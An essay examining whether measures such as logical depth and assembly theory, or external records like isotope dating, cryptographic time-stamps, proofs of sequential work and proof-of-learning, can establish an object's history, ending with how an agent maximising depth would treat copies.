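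A further problem with the version for states is that P may include a machine with the finished chain built into it. That machine can print all 640,000 bits at once, which gives the chain a causal depth of 1. Lucky coin tosses would have the same effect. Bennett excludes such shortcuts by requiring that the program not be too compressible. The preprint leaves P open and acknowledges that the measure's usefulness depends entirely on the choice of P.

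Even with a sensible choice of P, we would rarely know the minimum. The preprint discusses a cellular automaton called rule 110. Mathematicians have proved that if there is a drastic parallel shortcut for predicting this automaton, there is one for every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in a reasonable time. Most experts doubt that all these problems have such shortcuts, but nobody has ruled it out. The proof also covers only the worst case, so typical runs from simple starting states may be easier to predict.

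The choice of description matters here, as it does for thermodynamic depth. Israeli and Goldenfeld, whose work the preprint cites, found that grouping the cells of some automata, including rule 110, into suitable blocks makes their large-scale behaviour predictable. There may therefore be an easy way to predict everything we care about in a process, even when no shortcut is known for its details.

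### When does an object's history begin?

The preprint doesn't discuss copies, but its definitions show why they are awkward, because a copy's history depends on the starting state. In the table above, the history starts from the rules and the filler, so it includes the search for the original. If the starting state already contains the original, the copy's history is only reading the bits and writing them out.

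| What exists at the start | Longest chain of hashes behind the original | Longest chain of hashes behind the copy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The rules and the filler | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| The first 999 blocks | 1 | 1 |
| The finished original | None | None |

Every row describes the same events and differs only in where we start counting. The number of hashes doesn't distinguish the original from the copy in any row. For it to do so, we would have to start the original's history before the search and the copy's history after it, which amounts to supplying the same two different lists of available materials that we needed for relative depth.

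The same problem affects thermodynamic depth. Crutchfield and Shalizi point out that a state's total depth depends on when we judge the process to have started and how much depth had accumulated by then. This is one reason they prefer to measure the rate at which depth grows. Grassberger also objects, in *Randomness, Information, and Complexity* (2012, a corrected version of a 1991 paper), that Lloyd and Pagels never say how far back the histories should go.

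Nearly everything has the same long past if we avoid choosing a starting point and trace every history back to the beginning of the universe. A 0 printed this morning depended on a printer, the printer on its designers, and the designers on billions of years of evolution. The longest chain of events behind the 0 is about as long as the one behind the hash chain.

Starting the history when the particular object came into existence has the opposite effect. A bacterium in Bennett's flask may have formed 20 minutes ago, when its parent divided. Its history would then leave out all of evolution, which produced nearly everything interesting about it.

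I don't think there is a neutral starting point, because the right one depends on what we want to know. To find out whether the copyist did any work, we should start when the copying began, and the answer is no. But a long search did contribute to these bits, and we would see that only by starting before the search. We can't capture both facts in a single number for "the history of the copy".

A related choice is which past events count as part of an object's history. Grassberger raises this question for logical depth when he asks whether to treat outside influences on evolution as program or as noise. He writes that the environmental changes that killed the dinosaurs were just a large random fluctuation to an outside observer, but a crucial event to us, since we would not exist without them. He concludes that we should count whatever seems meaningful from our point of view, and accepts that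 this makes complexity partly subjective.

### Assembly theory

The chemist Lee Cronin, the physicist Sara Walker and their colleagues developed assembly theory, an approach based in chemistry, to recognise the products of evolution without knowing what kind of life, if any, produced them. It combines the number of steps required to build an object with the number of copies that exist.

The assembly index is the smallest number of joins needed to build an object from basic parts, when the builder can reuse anything made along the way. The basic parts are chemical bonds for molecules and single characters for strings. To build a string of 1,024 zeros, we can join two zeros, join two of the resulting pairs, and keep doubling the length. This takes ten joins, and no method takes fewer, because a join can at most double the length of the longest piece.

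A machine that adds one zero at a time would use 1,023 joins to make the same row, but the row's assembly index would still be 10. The index is the length of a shortest path, so it doesn't show which path the maker took. An original and its copy have the same index, and taking a slow route to a simple object doesn't raise it. In these respects it is like logical depth and the causal depth of a state.

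The joins counted by the index are idealised, and a chemist may have no reaction that carries them out. A real synthesis may take more steps than the index, or fewer if a single reaction forms several bonds at once. Reilly and Lloyd's description of the index as the minimal number of distinct reaction steps needed to make a compound is therefore inaccurate.

The index doesn't measure computing time either. If we replace the hashes and winning numbers in the hash chain with random ones of the same form, keeping the filler and the leading zeros, we get an invalid chain that took no searching to make. Both chains contain the same repeated filler and the same amount of random-looking material, so their assembly indices are almost certainly about the same. Repeated pieces lower the index, but it doesn't show whether a string satisfies the hash rules.

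### Counting copies

The second part of the theory is more unusual. Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Assembly theory explains and quantifies selection and evolution*, define the total assembly A of a collection of objects by the assembly equation:

A = the sum of e^(a_i) × (n_i − 1) / N_T over all the distinct kinds of object.

Here a_i is the assembly index of the i-th kind of object, n_i is its number of copies, and N_T is the total number of objects. Each additional join multiplies an object's weight by e, about 2.718, because the number of things one could build grows rapidly with each join.

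Suppose a sample contains 1,000 objects, and one kind has an assembly index of 15. Every other object is unique, so its n_i − 1 is zero and it adds nothing. The value of e^15 is about 3,269,017.

| Copies of the index-15 object | Assembly of the sample |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | About 3,269 |
| 10 | About 29,421 |
| 1,000 | About 3,265,748 |

An object found only once scores zero, however complicated it is. The reasoning is that a single complicated object could be an accident, but the same accident is very unlikely to happen twice. If we find two or more copies, something probably made them reliably, such as an organism or a factory.

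The assembly equation treats copies in the opposite way to depth. Two identical hash chains are barely deeper than one, but in a collection of otherwise unique objects, adding the second chain raises the assembly from zero to an enormous number. The result is the same whichever chain came first, and whether the second was copied or re-created independently.

Assembly also deals with lucky accidents in a way that none of the other measures does. A single Swampman would add nothing to the assembly of a collection. But neither would a novelist's only manuscript, even if it took ten years to write. Once somebody photocopies the manuscript, its content contributes a great deal, even though no more writing has been done.

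Bennett's solution of copied random DNA illustrates what assembly measures. The molecules are long and irregular, so they have high assembly indices, and the enzymes have made many copies of each. The solution therefore has high assembly even though its random sequences are shallow. A defender of the theory could reply that this result is correct because the enzymes came from living things. I think that is fair, but it means that high assembly is evidence of a reliable copying process somewhere in the past, not of long work on the thing copied.

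### A threshold for life

The theory's best-known practical claim is that molecules with an assembly index above about 15, found in detectable amounts, are a sign of life. Marshall and colleagues made this claim in *Identifying molecules as biosignatures with assembly theory and mass spectrometry* (2021). They calculated the index for millions of molecules in a chemical database, then broke up a smaller set of known molecules in a mass spectrometer, an instrument that sorts fragments by mass. Molecules with higher indices tended to produce a larger number of distinct fragments, so they could estimate the index of an unknown molecule without first working out its structure.

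They tried the method on mixtures from living and non-living sources. NASA supplied some of the samples without revealing what they were, including an extract from the Murchison meteorite, which is rich in carbon compounds. Only samples from living things, or from products made by them, gave readings above about 15. A low reading does not rule out life, because organisms also make many simple molecules.

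The threshold therefore rests on the samples tested and on an argument that chance should rarely produce the same complicated molecule in bulk. Robert Hazen, a mineralogist, and his colleagues challenged it in 2024. They calculated assembly indices for heteropolyanions, clusters of atoms that can form in water without any living thing and become building blocks of some mineral crystals. The values ranged from 2 to 21, with the highest in the rare minerals ewingite and ilmajokite. Hazen and his colleagues concluded that an index of 15 or more is not an unambiguous sign of life.

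Walker, Cronin and two colleagues replied in the same year that the threshold was an experimental result for organic molecules, not a requirement of the theory. Hazen's team had calculated its indices rather than measuring them, and the four thought a threshold for inorganic chemistry would need its own measurements.

The original measurements still stand after the reply, since nobody has shown that a lifeless organic sample gives a reading above 15. But the reply weakens the claim that the index can be used to recognise unfamiliar life. If every kind of chemistry needs its own threshold, researchers have to set each threshold using samples of known origin, and on another planet they may not know the origin of any sample.

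In 2025 Patarroyo and colleagues, including Walker and Cronin, extended the theory to inorganic molecules and to repeating structures such as crystals. In one example, they represented stacks of atomic layers as strings and compared faults placed at random with faults arranged by design. This work addresses the kind of material that Hazen's team had raised, but it compares only model strings and does not provide the measured threshold that Walker and Cronin had asked for.

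### Is the index just compression?

The computer scientist Hector Zenil and his colleagues made a different criticism in two papers published in 2024. In one, they applied ordinary compression methods to the molecular data used in the 2021 study and reported that the methods separated living from non-living samples at least as well as the assembly index did. In the other, they argued that the index is a version of Lempel–Ziv compression, which many file-compression programs use to save space by replacing repeated passages with references to earlier ones. On this view, assembly theory renames an old approximation of information content and does not explain selection or evolution.

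In *Assembly Theory and its Relationship with Computational Complexity*, first posted in 2024, Kempes and colleagues, who are proponents of the theory, replied to its critics. They gave examples in which the assembly index and standard compression methods, including a variant of Lempel–Ziv, treat the same strings differently, so the quantities are not equivalent. They also said the critics had left out half the theory, because assembly depends on the number of copies as well as the index.

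The examples show that the index is not identical to those compression methods, but not that it is better evidence of an object's past. Two ways of counting repeated parts can disagree about particular strings and still sort samples about equally well, as Zenil's first paper reported. The number of copies does add something, but it could be combined with any measure of complexity. If compressed length replaced the assembly index in the equation, a unique object would still score zero.

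Reilly and Lloyd avoid this dispute and suggest adding to the index the free energy and time used in each step of building a compound. That would distinguish a wasteful synthesis from an efficient one, which the index alone can't do. But both syntheses end with the same molecule, so a chemist who received only the product couldn't work out how much energy was used to make it.

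## Can records or physical traces certify what structure cannot?

People who doubt an object's history usually have more to go on than a string of bits. They can examine the material more closely, or look for traces left elsewhere when the object was made. A natural reply to the problem of identical copies is therefore that no real forgery is perfect, and a close enough look will always find a difference.

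For physical objects this is nearly always true. But two genuine Vermeers also differ atom by atom, so we need a difference that depends on the history in dispute.

### Lead in a false Vermeer

Han van Meegeren's fake Vermeers show how such a test works. According to the University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Art Forgery*, Dutch authorities arrested him after the Second World War for selling Vermeers to the Nazis, and he defended himself by saying he had painted them. He said he had also painted the famous *Disciples at Emmaus*. A panel of experts judged the paintings forgeries, but some of its members thought *Emmaus* might be real. *Wei-lun Toh tells a story of forgery and chemical detectives* reports that van Meegeren's ultramarine contained traces of cobalt blue, a pigment that did not exist in Vermeer's time. Some buyers and art historians still refused to believe him.

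A test of the lead in the white paint settled the matter. Keisch, Feller and colleagues (1967), in *Dating and Authenticating Works of Art by Measurement of Natural Alpha Emitters*, used lead-210, a radioactive isotope with a half-life of 22 years. Lead ore contains a little radium-226, which decays through several steps into lead-210 and keeps replacing what is lost. Smelting removes most of the radium but leaves the lead-210 in the metal. From then on the excess lead-210, beyond what the remaining radium can replace, halves every 22 years:

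excess after t years = excess at smelting × 2^(−t/22).

In paint that is 300 years old, lead-210 and radium-226 should therefore decay at almost the same rate. Keisch measured lead-210 through polonium-210, one of its decay products. In white lead from *Emmaus* he found about 8.5 polonium decays per minute per gram, compared with 0.8 for radium, an excess of 7.7. For each possible age, we can work out how large the excess must have been at smelting.

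| Supposed age of the lead | Half-lives since smelting | Excess at smelting, in decays per minute per gram |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 years | 1.4 | About 20 |
| 100 years | 4.5 | About 180 |
| 300 years | 13.6 | About 98,000 |

To supply 98,000 decays, the ore would have needed about 0.13 grams of uranium for every gram of lead, which is implausibly high for ordinary lead ore. An age of 30 years is consistent with ordinary ore and fits the date of 1937, when van Meegeren painted the picture. A booklet from the United States Atomic Energy Commission reports that measurements of the same isotopes showed a supposed Frans Hals to be no more than 50 years old.

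The test dates when the lead was smelted, not when the picture was painted. A copy that one of Vermeer's neighbours made in 1670 would pass. Lab Manager's *Exposing Modern Forgers* notes that forgers often use old materials for this reason, and that van Meegeren scraped old pictures and painted on them. So the test can refute a claimed date but cannot confirm it.

This method does not depend on logical depth, because the isotope evidence that exposed van Meegeren is as shallow as the old rock's. The method also does not work for digital files, because any physical differences are in the disks and are not preserved when the file is copied.

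### Traces in the surroundings

If we can learn nothing more from the object alone, we can treat its surroundings as part of it. The person who searched for the hash chain used electricity, warmed a room and probably told someone about the search. The copyist left an entry in a server's download log. Someone who wants to pass off the copy as the original has to forge or remove such traces as well.

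There can be a great many records of the same fact. Bennett cites work by the physicists Jess Riedel and Wojciech Zurek on sunlight, which scatters off everyday objects and produces "massively redundant records" of their positions. Redundancy helps most when the records are hard to alter together. If a forger has an even chance of falsifying each of 20 separately kept records, the chance of falsifying them all is about one in a million. If all 20 are in one database, a forger with a single password may be able to falsify them all.

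Records can supply much of the evidence about an object's history that its structure cannot. Swapping two identical files changes nothing, but a log can distinguish them by recording that the search produced the one on the disk in the left-hand drawer. People ordinarily establish provenance this way, and it usually works.

A record's value as evidence, however, depends on its link to the object. If someone secretly swaps the disks, the log still describes what happened accurately but now refers to the wrong disk. A serial number on the casing helps only if the casing itself can be trusted. Somebody has to vouch for where the disk has been since the search.

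Widening the object also fails when the traces are gone or inaccessible. If the server deletes its logs after 90 days and everyone involved forgets, the two files may have had different histories that no available evidence can distinguish. A ledger is also an object with a disputed history. We can check it against another ledger, but eventually we have to trust a person or a record that would have been too hard to forge.

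Even a vast collection of consistent records could mislead. Bennett extends his argument about Boltzmann brains to a perfectly reflecting box a million light years across, centred on the sun. Given enough time, he argues, chance fluctuations that recreate just the solar system, including storage media full of evidence for billions of years of history, would vastly outnumber true recurrences. Collecting more documents about a painting can't rule out such a fluctuation, though investigators don't need to worry about it.

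### What a time-stamp establishes

A digital file can be changed without leaving any mark on the disk. In *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, Haber and Stornetta (1991) contrasted this with a laboratory notebook, whose numbered, sewn-in pages make it hard to insert an entry later. They wanted the same protection for files, even if the person keeping them was dishonest.

In their linking scheme, a client sends a time-stamping service the hash of a document, which keeps the contents private. The service returns a signed certificate that includes details of the previous request. The nth certificate is

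C_n = (n, t_n, id_n, y_n, L_n), where L_n = (t_(n−1), id_(n−1), y_(n−1), H(L_(n−1))).

Here t_n is the time, id_n identifies the client, y_n is the hash of the document and H is another hash function. L_n links each certificate to the one before it. The service also gives the client the identity of whoever made the next request.

Suppose that on Friday the service agrees to backdate a client's document to Monday. Other clients already hold Monday's certificates, and none of them contains the new document's hash. Inserting it would require finding two inputs with the same hash, which a good hash function makes infeasible. The service also can't issue a certificate for next Friday, because that certificate has to contain requests nobody has made yet. A suspicious challenger can follow the links from client to client in both directions. Haber and Stornetta say the only spoof left is a fake chain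 of certificates long enough to exhaust the challenger.

Their other scheme has no central service. The document's hash selects a set of clients as witnesses, who each sign and date it. If one client in ten would lie and the scheme requires 20 witnesses, a forger has to try about 10^20 hashes to find one that selects only liars.

Publishing the hashes in a newspaper makes a chain harder to fake, because a forger would also have to alter the copies in libraries. *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (Bayer, Haber and Stornetta, 1992) proposes combining hashes in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, until one hash remains to be printed. With a million documents, each client needs to keep only 20 other hashes to prove that theirs was included. *The first blockchain or how to time stamp a digital document* (Decentralized Thoughts, 2020) says that the company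 Surety has used these ideas since 1995, with its hashes appearing in the *New York Times*.

Bayer and his co-authors also set out the general principle. Someone can show that a document existed before a certain moment by using it to cause an event that other people observe, such as the printing of its hash. They can show that it was created after a certain moment by including something nobody could have predicted, such as that day's news.

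A time-stamp alone gives only the first kind of evidence. An author may keep a document for years before stamping it, so Haber and Stornetta regard a stamp as evidence only that nobody has back-dated the document. They also set out to stamp "the data, not the medium", so the stamp fits every exact copy equally well. If the searcher stamps the hash chain on Monday and the copyist stamps it on Tuesday, we learn that the chain existed by Monday. But a copyist who stamps the chain before the searcher does will have the earlier stamp.

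Time-stamps also become doubtful if someone finds a way to break the hash function they rely on. Stamping the old record again with a better function prevents this, if it is done before the old function is broken. Haber and Stornetta first suggested stamping only the old certificate, but Bayer and his co-authors corrected this. The new stamp has to cover the document too, or a forger could later match the old certificate with a different document.

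### Proving that work took place

A time-stamp does not show how much work went into a document. *Publicly verifiable proofs of sequential work* (Mahmoody, Moran and Vadhan, 2013) introduced a kind of record that does, and *Simple proofs of sequential work* (Cohen and Pietrzak, 2018) gave another construction.

A verifier first issues a random string, the challenge. The prover then computes N hashes. Each hash depends on the challenge and on earlier results, so extra processors don't help, although they would with the hash chain. The prover combines all the results into a single hash and sends it to the verifier, after which it is infeasible to change any of them.

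The verifier can pick t results at random and check that each follows correctly from the ones it depends on, without repeating the whole computation. A prover who carried out only 80 per cent of the successive steps would pass with probability at most 0.8^t, which is less than 1 per cent for 21 checks. The guarantee assumes that the hash function behaves like a random one.

The fresh challenge also fixes a weakness in Bennett's statistical test, which assumes that there is nothing to copy. Nobody can have stored the answer to a challenge that did not exist yet, so the first answer to appear is strong evidence that someone performed about N successive steps after the challenge was set.

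A proof of sequential work is not evidence that the person presenting it did the computation, because the proof is a file and any copy is as valid as the original. Landerreche, Schaffner and Stevens (2018), in *Cryptographic timestamping through Sequential Work*, use this in a protocol that lets any party "borrow" other people's proofs to certify the age of its own records, losing only a constant amount of age. Putting the prover's name into the challenge would stop a rival from claiming the proof under another name, but the named person could still have paid somebody else to run the computer.

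### States that nobody can copy

Anyone who has one of these records can copy it by reading its bits. But in 1982 William Wootters and Wojciech Zurek, and independently Dennis Dieks, proved that no machine can clone an unknown quantum state.

Suppose a machine can copy a particle in state |0⟩ to give |00⟩, and one in state |1⟩ to give |11⟩. Quantum mechanics is linear, so if we give the machine the superposition (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2, it must produce (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2. Two separate copies of the superposition would be (|00⟩ + |01⟩ + |10⟩ + |11⟩)/2, which is a different state. So a machine that can copy |0⟩ and |1⟩ cannot copy their superpositions.

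The no-cloning theorem prevents a thief from duplicating a particle whose state the thief doesn't know, but the person who prepared the particle can still prepare another in the same way. If that person made only one and kept no record of how, nobody can copy the state as they could copy a file.

A quantum state can be unique without revealing its history. Bennett points out that different mixtures of quantum states are indistinguishable if they have the same density operator, a mathematical summary of everything that measurements can reveal. For example, one lamp might emit photons polarised horizontally or vertically at random, and another might emit them polarised along one of the two diagonals at random. No measurement can show which lamp the photons came from, however many we collect. Quantum teleportation can also move a state from one particle to another, destroying it in the first.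 Only one instance of the state remains, but it does not reveal which particle carried it before.

### Proof-of-learning

Training a large machine-learning model is expensive, while copying the finished file costs almost nothing, so an owner may want to prove that they trained a model and did not steal it. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed a record meant to certify that history.

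Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, in many small steps. At each step the computer takes a random batch of data, calculates how the model's error on that batch changes with each weight, and moves the weights slightly in the direction that reduces it:

W_t = W_(t−1) − η × g_t,

where g_t is the calculated slope and η sets the size of the step. The owner keeps a log of the weights at regular intervals, along with the settings and the batch used at each step. They encrypt the log for the verifier, sign it and time-stamp it, so that nobody else can copy it and claim to have published it first.

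To check the log, the verifier starts from one saved set of weights, repeats the training up to the next saved set and compares the result with the log. The verifier gives priority to the intervals with the largest changes, where errors in a false log should be easiest to see. If training makes 100 passes through the data, with 1,000 steps in each and a save every 100 steps, the log contains about 1,000 sets of weights. Checking one interval per pass means repeating 10,000 steps, or a tenth of the training. The verifier also checks that the first weights were random or came from a model with its own proof, because otherwise someone could present a finished model as a lucky starting point.

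The comparison has to allow for some error, because the same training gives slightly different results on different hardware. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, a 2021 paper on removing data from trained models, points out that several different sets of weights may fall within the allowed error, so repeating a step shows that the next entry in the log is plausible, not that the step took place. The log therefore still doesn't distinguish actual history from plausible history, which it was designed to do.

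Jia and colleagues argued that producing a false log would take at least as much work as training the model. But papers published in 2022 and 2023 reported that false logs could pass verification with much less work. Nicolas Papernot co-wrote both the original proposal and the 2023 paper, *Proof-of-Learning Is Currently More Broken Than You Think*. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) cites the 2023 paper's finding of "systemic vulnerabilities" and says that an adequate remedy depends on a better understanding of optimisation, the mathematics of training.

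Several groups have since proposed replacements. *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* (Chang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) analyses how honest records differ from forged ones and reports that its scheme resisted attacks that had defeated earlier schemes. *PoLO* (2025) embeds a series of linked watermarks in the model during training instead of keeping a log of weights. It reports 99 per cent accuracy in detecting the watermarks and tests the scheme against two new kinds of forgery. These results are encouraging, but the 2021 proposal had also withstood the forgeries considered in its own paper.

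Zero-knowledge proofs would give a firmer guarantee. They let a trainer prove that a computation followed the stated rules without revealing the data. But the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) calls proving training "substantially harder" than proving that a finished model produced a given output. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) cite a 2025 system that takes just under a second per update for a model with 10 million weights, and consider such methods usually too slow to be practical.

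Liu and Sharma's own method records a quick fingerprint of the weights at every update and repeats a random selection of updates in full. If a trainer adds 500 undeclared updates and the system repeats 1 per cent of all updates, the chance that it repeats none of the 500 is about 0.7 per cent. Liu and Sharma tested the method on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. Training the largest with the method took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory.

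That is practical at this scale, though the largest commercial models are far bigger. The fast version also relies on an engineering assumption. The trainer runs a disguised program that signs the records, and the guarantee holds only if the trainer can't alter or imitate that program. So the verifier still has to trust a small piece of software, but not the trainer's whole account of the training.

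Some users may not need to know how a model was trained. *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (2026) proposes certificates of a model's statistical validity that the trainer produces once and anyone can check. Such a certificate would be equally true of a stolen copy of the model.

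## Would an agent that values depth make copies?

An agent could value an object's depth regardless of how the object came about, just as a buyer who cares only how good a model is loses little if it turns out to be a stolen copy. Such an agent ranks outcomes by the logical depth of what exists in them. A copy of a deep object is as deep as the original and takes far less work to make. Whether the agent would therefore make as many copies as it can depends on how it adds up the depth of a world with many objects in it.

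### Depth as a good in itself

Bennett proposed depth as a measure of what a message is worth to the person who receives it. Some later writers treat depth as good in itself, whether or not anyone uses it.

*The value added of organized information* (Gnoli, 2015) starts from the philosopher Luciano Floridi's view that all information has intrinsic value. Because everything contains information, Gnoli worried that everything might have the same value, so he used depth to rank it. Life builds on matter, minds on life, societies on minds and cultural heritage on societies, and each level is deeper than the one before. Molecules are therefore valuable, but monuments are much more so, and documents may be the deepest things of all. According to the abstract, the deepest things are especially valuable because they "could not be recreated without repeating the whole path". But that holds only once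 the last instance is gone, because anyone with a photocopier can copy a surviving document without repeating any of the path.

Vidal and Delahaye built a fuller system on the same idea. They mean it for any agent that makes value judgements, whether a person, an organisation, a robot or an extraterrestrial, and they suggest that the growth of depth could replace human happiness as what utilitarians maximise. Their ethics has three imperatives: to preserve depth, to augment it, and to "recursively promote" whatever preserves or augments it. A composer who writes a new piece augments depth. Recording the piece on a CD makes it less likely to disappear, founding a library provides a place to keep the CD, and helping a government that pays for libraries supports all of these activities. A library's security system is not very deep, but it has value under the third imperative because it protects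 deeper objects.

Vidal and Delahaye define depth as the running time of the shortest program, which is simpler than Bennett's final definition. The argument about copies is the same under either definition.

Zenil (2018), in *A Review and Introduction to New Aspects of Digital and Computational Approaches*, credits Bennett with introducing this kind of ethics and accepts depth only as a general guide. He thinks it may explain why people hoard things, and why they may favour museums and space exploration over giving money to the poor. But he finds that it helps little with particular decisions, since killing a neighbour may or may not increase the world's depth. He proposes combining frameworks instead, with rules that a person or machine can simulate step by step for everyday choices and more open-ended principles for the long term.

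### Five ways to add it up

Vidal and Delahaye divide the universe into components C1, C2, …, Cn, which could be people, countries or galaxies, and list five quantities an agent might try to maximise.

To compare the five, suppose the components are three shelves. The first holds a work of depth 100, in arbitrary units, and the second holds an unrelated work of depth 60. The third is empty, and the agent can fill it with either a duplicate of the first work or a new, unrelated work of depth 10. In the table, D is logical depth, and C1 + C2 + C3 means the contents of all three shelves treated as one object.

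| Total, with Vidal and Delahaye's name for it | What the agent maximises | With the duplicate | With the new work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The whole ("global") | D(C1 + C2 + C3) | About 160 | 170 |
| The sum ("additive") | D(C1) + D(C2) + D(C3) | 260 | 170 |
| The minimum ("egalitarian") | The smallest of the three depths | 60 | 10 |
| The maximum ("elitist") | The largest of the three depths | 100 | 100 |
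| The product ("Nashian") | D(C1) × D(C2) × D(C3) | 600,000 | 60,000 |

The figures for the whole are based on a computer that does one thing at a time, and they don't account for how significance levels add up when we combine objects.

An agent that maximises the sum of the objects' depths would make the duplicate, but one that maximises the depth of the whole collection would make the new work because, as Vidal and Delahaye note, two identical books in one library together have almost the same value as one.

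An agent that uses the minimum or the Nash product also chooses the duplicate. The minimum depends only on the poorest shelf, and a shelf with a work of depth 10 would be poorer than either of the others. The Nash product falls sharply if any shelf has little on it. An agent that uses the maximum has no reason to prefer either option, since neither is deeper than what it already has.

The product has another problem if the number of components can change. Adding a component of depth d multiplies the product by d, so it raises the product only if d is greater than 1. A work that takes half a million steps has a depth of 500,000 if we count in steps and 0.5 if we count in millions of steps. The agent would add it in the first case but not in the second.

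Vidal and Delahaye compare the choice to the old dispute among utilitarians over whether to maximise total or average happiness. None of their five rules is an average, but for a fixed number of components an average ranks outcomes as the sum does. The two rankings can differ if the agent may also choose to add no third work. The average depth of the first two works is 80. Adding the duplicate raises it to about 87 and adding the new work lowers it to about 57, so an agent that maximises the average would rather have no third work than an original one of depth 10.

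Vidal and Delahaye don't choose between the five. They say that each has arguments in its favour and that the same choice arises in any ethics with a measurable good. This is true, but the choice matters more for depth than for most other goods because depth is easy to copy. They point out that sharing knowledge with everyone over the internet is much easier than sharing oil.

### Filling a disk with one object

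The problem with the sum is that it gives the agent a large incentive to copy, since each copy takes little work and counts in full. Finding another chain like the 1,000-block hash chain, but with different filler, takes about 1.05 billion hashes and adds 262 million to the sum, at a significance level of 2,000 bits. Copying the existing chain also adds 262 million, but takes only as long as writing 640,000 bits. Even if writing one bit took as long as computing one hash, the agent could make about 1,600 copies in the time it takes to find one new chain. With the more realistic estimates of 100,000 operations per hash and ten per bit, it could make about 16 million.

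The agent would soon be limited by storage rather than time. A one-terabyte disk holds 12.5 million copies of the chain, and an agent that counted each file as a component would fill the disk with them.

It would still have a reason to do some original work first. Suppose the rules required each block's hash to begin with 30 zeros instead of 20. The search would take about a thousand times as long, and the chain would be about a thousand times as deep without increasing in length. The agent would have to do this search only once, and all 12.5 million copies would gain the extra depth. If computing one hash took as long as writing one bit, the search would take less time than writing the copies. So an agent that maximises the sum would make a single object as deep as it could, then replace everything else with duplicates of it. The assembly equation, which gives more weight to objects with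 many copies, would also assign such a disk a high value.

This behaviour depends on where we draw the boundaries between components. If the whole disk is one component, a second copy on it adds almost nothing. If the components are countries, the agent has a reason to put one copy in each, which makes about 200 copies rather than millions. If the whole universe is a single component, the sum and the whole are the same quantity. If each library is a component, moving a spare copy from a library that has two to one that has none raises the sum, even though the world still contains the same books.

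Boundaries can also make the sum too small. If one library holds the coin tosses r and another holds the scrambled chain y, each string is shallow, so the sum is close to zero, even though a reader who visited both libraries could quickly recover the chain.

Vidal and Delahaye say that the additive conception emphasizes distributing complexity evenly. It does encourage spreading copies across places, because a second copy adds to the total only in a place that lacks the first. But a more even distribution doesn't generally raise the total, since depths of 50 and 50 have the same sum as depths of 100 and 0.

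Summing the depths of the components is more attractive when the components are people, because most of us think a second happy person is as good as the first, however alike they are. Measuring everyone together gives a different result. Zenil notes that depth is not additive, so two beings do not automatically have twice the depth of one, because much of what each contains is redundant. He also warns that more people could exhaust the world's resources and eventually lower its depth, so the theory gives no clear answer on whether to have children.

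Vidal and Delahaye face a similar difficulty. They admit that their ethics, strictly applied, would seem to value a genius above an average person. They avoid this by giving all humans equal rights, which they say fits best with democracy and makes society work better. This is sensible, but it treats people as equals whatever their depth. The case for counting each person separately seems to rest on each having a life of their own, which the 12.5 million files on the disk do not have.

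### One processor or many

An agent that maximises the depth of the whole has no reason to fill a disk with duplicates, but it may still do a great deal of pointless original work. Vidal and Delahaye offer Bitcoin's blockchain as an example of depth linked with intrinsic value. Zenil considers it wasteful because mining increases the world's depth artificially, using up electricity and natural resources without any evident benefit. Each new chain with fresh filler adds another 262 million to the depth of the whole, so the agent could go on mining for ever.

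The whole also gives different answers on different computers. On a serial machine, which takes one step at a time, the depths of unrelated works add up, and this is why the new work raised the total from 160 to 170. A parallel machine with enough processors can compute all the works at once and finishes when the slowest is done. For two independent systems A and B, Machta gives the rule

D(A and B together) = the larger of D(A) and D(B).

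On such a machine, the whole has a depth of 100 before the third shelf is filled, and its depth is still 100 after either the duplicate or the new work is added. Creating an original work of depth 10 therefore adds no more depth than copying does, which is none. For unrelated works, Vidal and Delahaye's global total is then the same as their elitist one.

A machine with a limited number of processors falls in between. With two processors, one could compute the work of depth 100 while the other computed the work of depth 60 and then the new work of depth 10. The second would finish at 70, so the total would still be 100. The agent could add another 30 units of unrelated work without increasing the total.

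Machta had a good reason for preferring the parallel version, which he illustrated with a toy model of the solar system. He roughly estimated the work needed to simulate something by multiplying its mass by the time it takes to reach a typical present state. For the sun he used 10^30 kilograms and a million years, and for the biosphere 10^20 kilograms and a billion years.

| | Work to simulate, in kilogram-years | Time, in years |
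| --- | --- | --- |
| The sun | 10^36 | 10^6 |
| The biosphere | 10^29 | 10^9 |

Machta calls the comparison crude and says the numbers themselves are not the point. On these figures, an agent that cared about total work, counted serially, would care ten million times as much about the sun as about all life on Earth, because the sun is so big. An agent that counted parallel steps would rank the biosphere a thousand times higher than the sun, because the parallel total depends only on the deepest thing there is.

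A parallel total can still grow if new work depends on the deepest existing work. Machta's relative depth obeys the inequality

D(A) ≤ D(A|B) + D(B),

where D(A|B) is the number of parallel steps needed to produce A from B. If the agent fills the third shelf with something that needs another 10 steps after the first work is complete, and that has no quicker route, the total rises to 110. In the same way, adding 1,000 blocks to the end of a hash chain doubles the number of successive rounds behind it, while a separate chain of 1,000 blocks adds no rounds at all. An agent that used this measure would write sequels to its deepest work and ignore everything else.

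The example of the shelves also assumes that the works have nothing in common, which is rarely true of things people make. In the discussion printed with his 1994 chapter, someone asked Bennett how the complexity of his beer-can pull-tab compared with that of the Alhambra, the Moorish palace in Granada. He answered that the Alhambra is deeper, "but maybe not much", since both contain evidence of the general scope of biological and cultural evolution. If he is right, a library that already has a few thousand books gains little depth from another novel, even on a serial machine, because most of the novel's depth comes from a history that the other books share. The depth of the whole collection does distinguish a new work from a copy, but for many new works the difference may be small.

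### Reasons to copy that remain

An agent can find a copy useful even if it assigns the copy no value of its own. Apart from insurance against loss, the main reason to make copies comes from Vidal and Delahaye's third imperative. They argue that libraries help build further complexity because copies give people access to deep work they can build on. They compare this to a computer that runs faster if it keeps the same data in several places.

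In the hash chain, for example, anyone who wants to add block 1,001 needs the hash of block 1,000, and so needs a copy of that block. The copy adds nothing to the depth of the whole, but it lets them add the new block with about a million hashes. Without it, they would have to search for the first 1,000 blocks again, which takes a thousand times as long.

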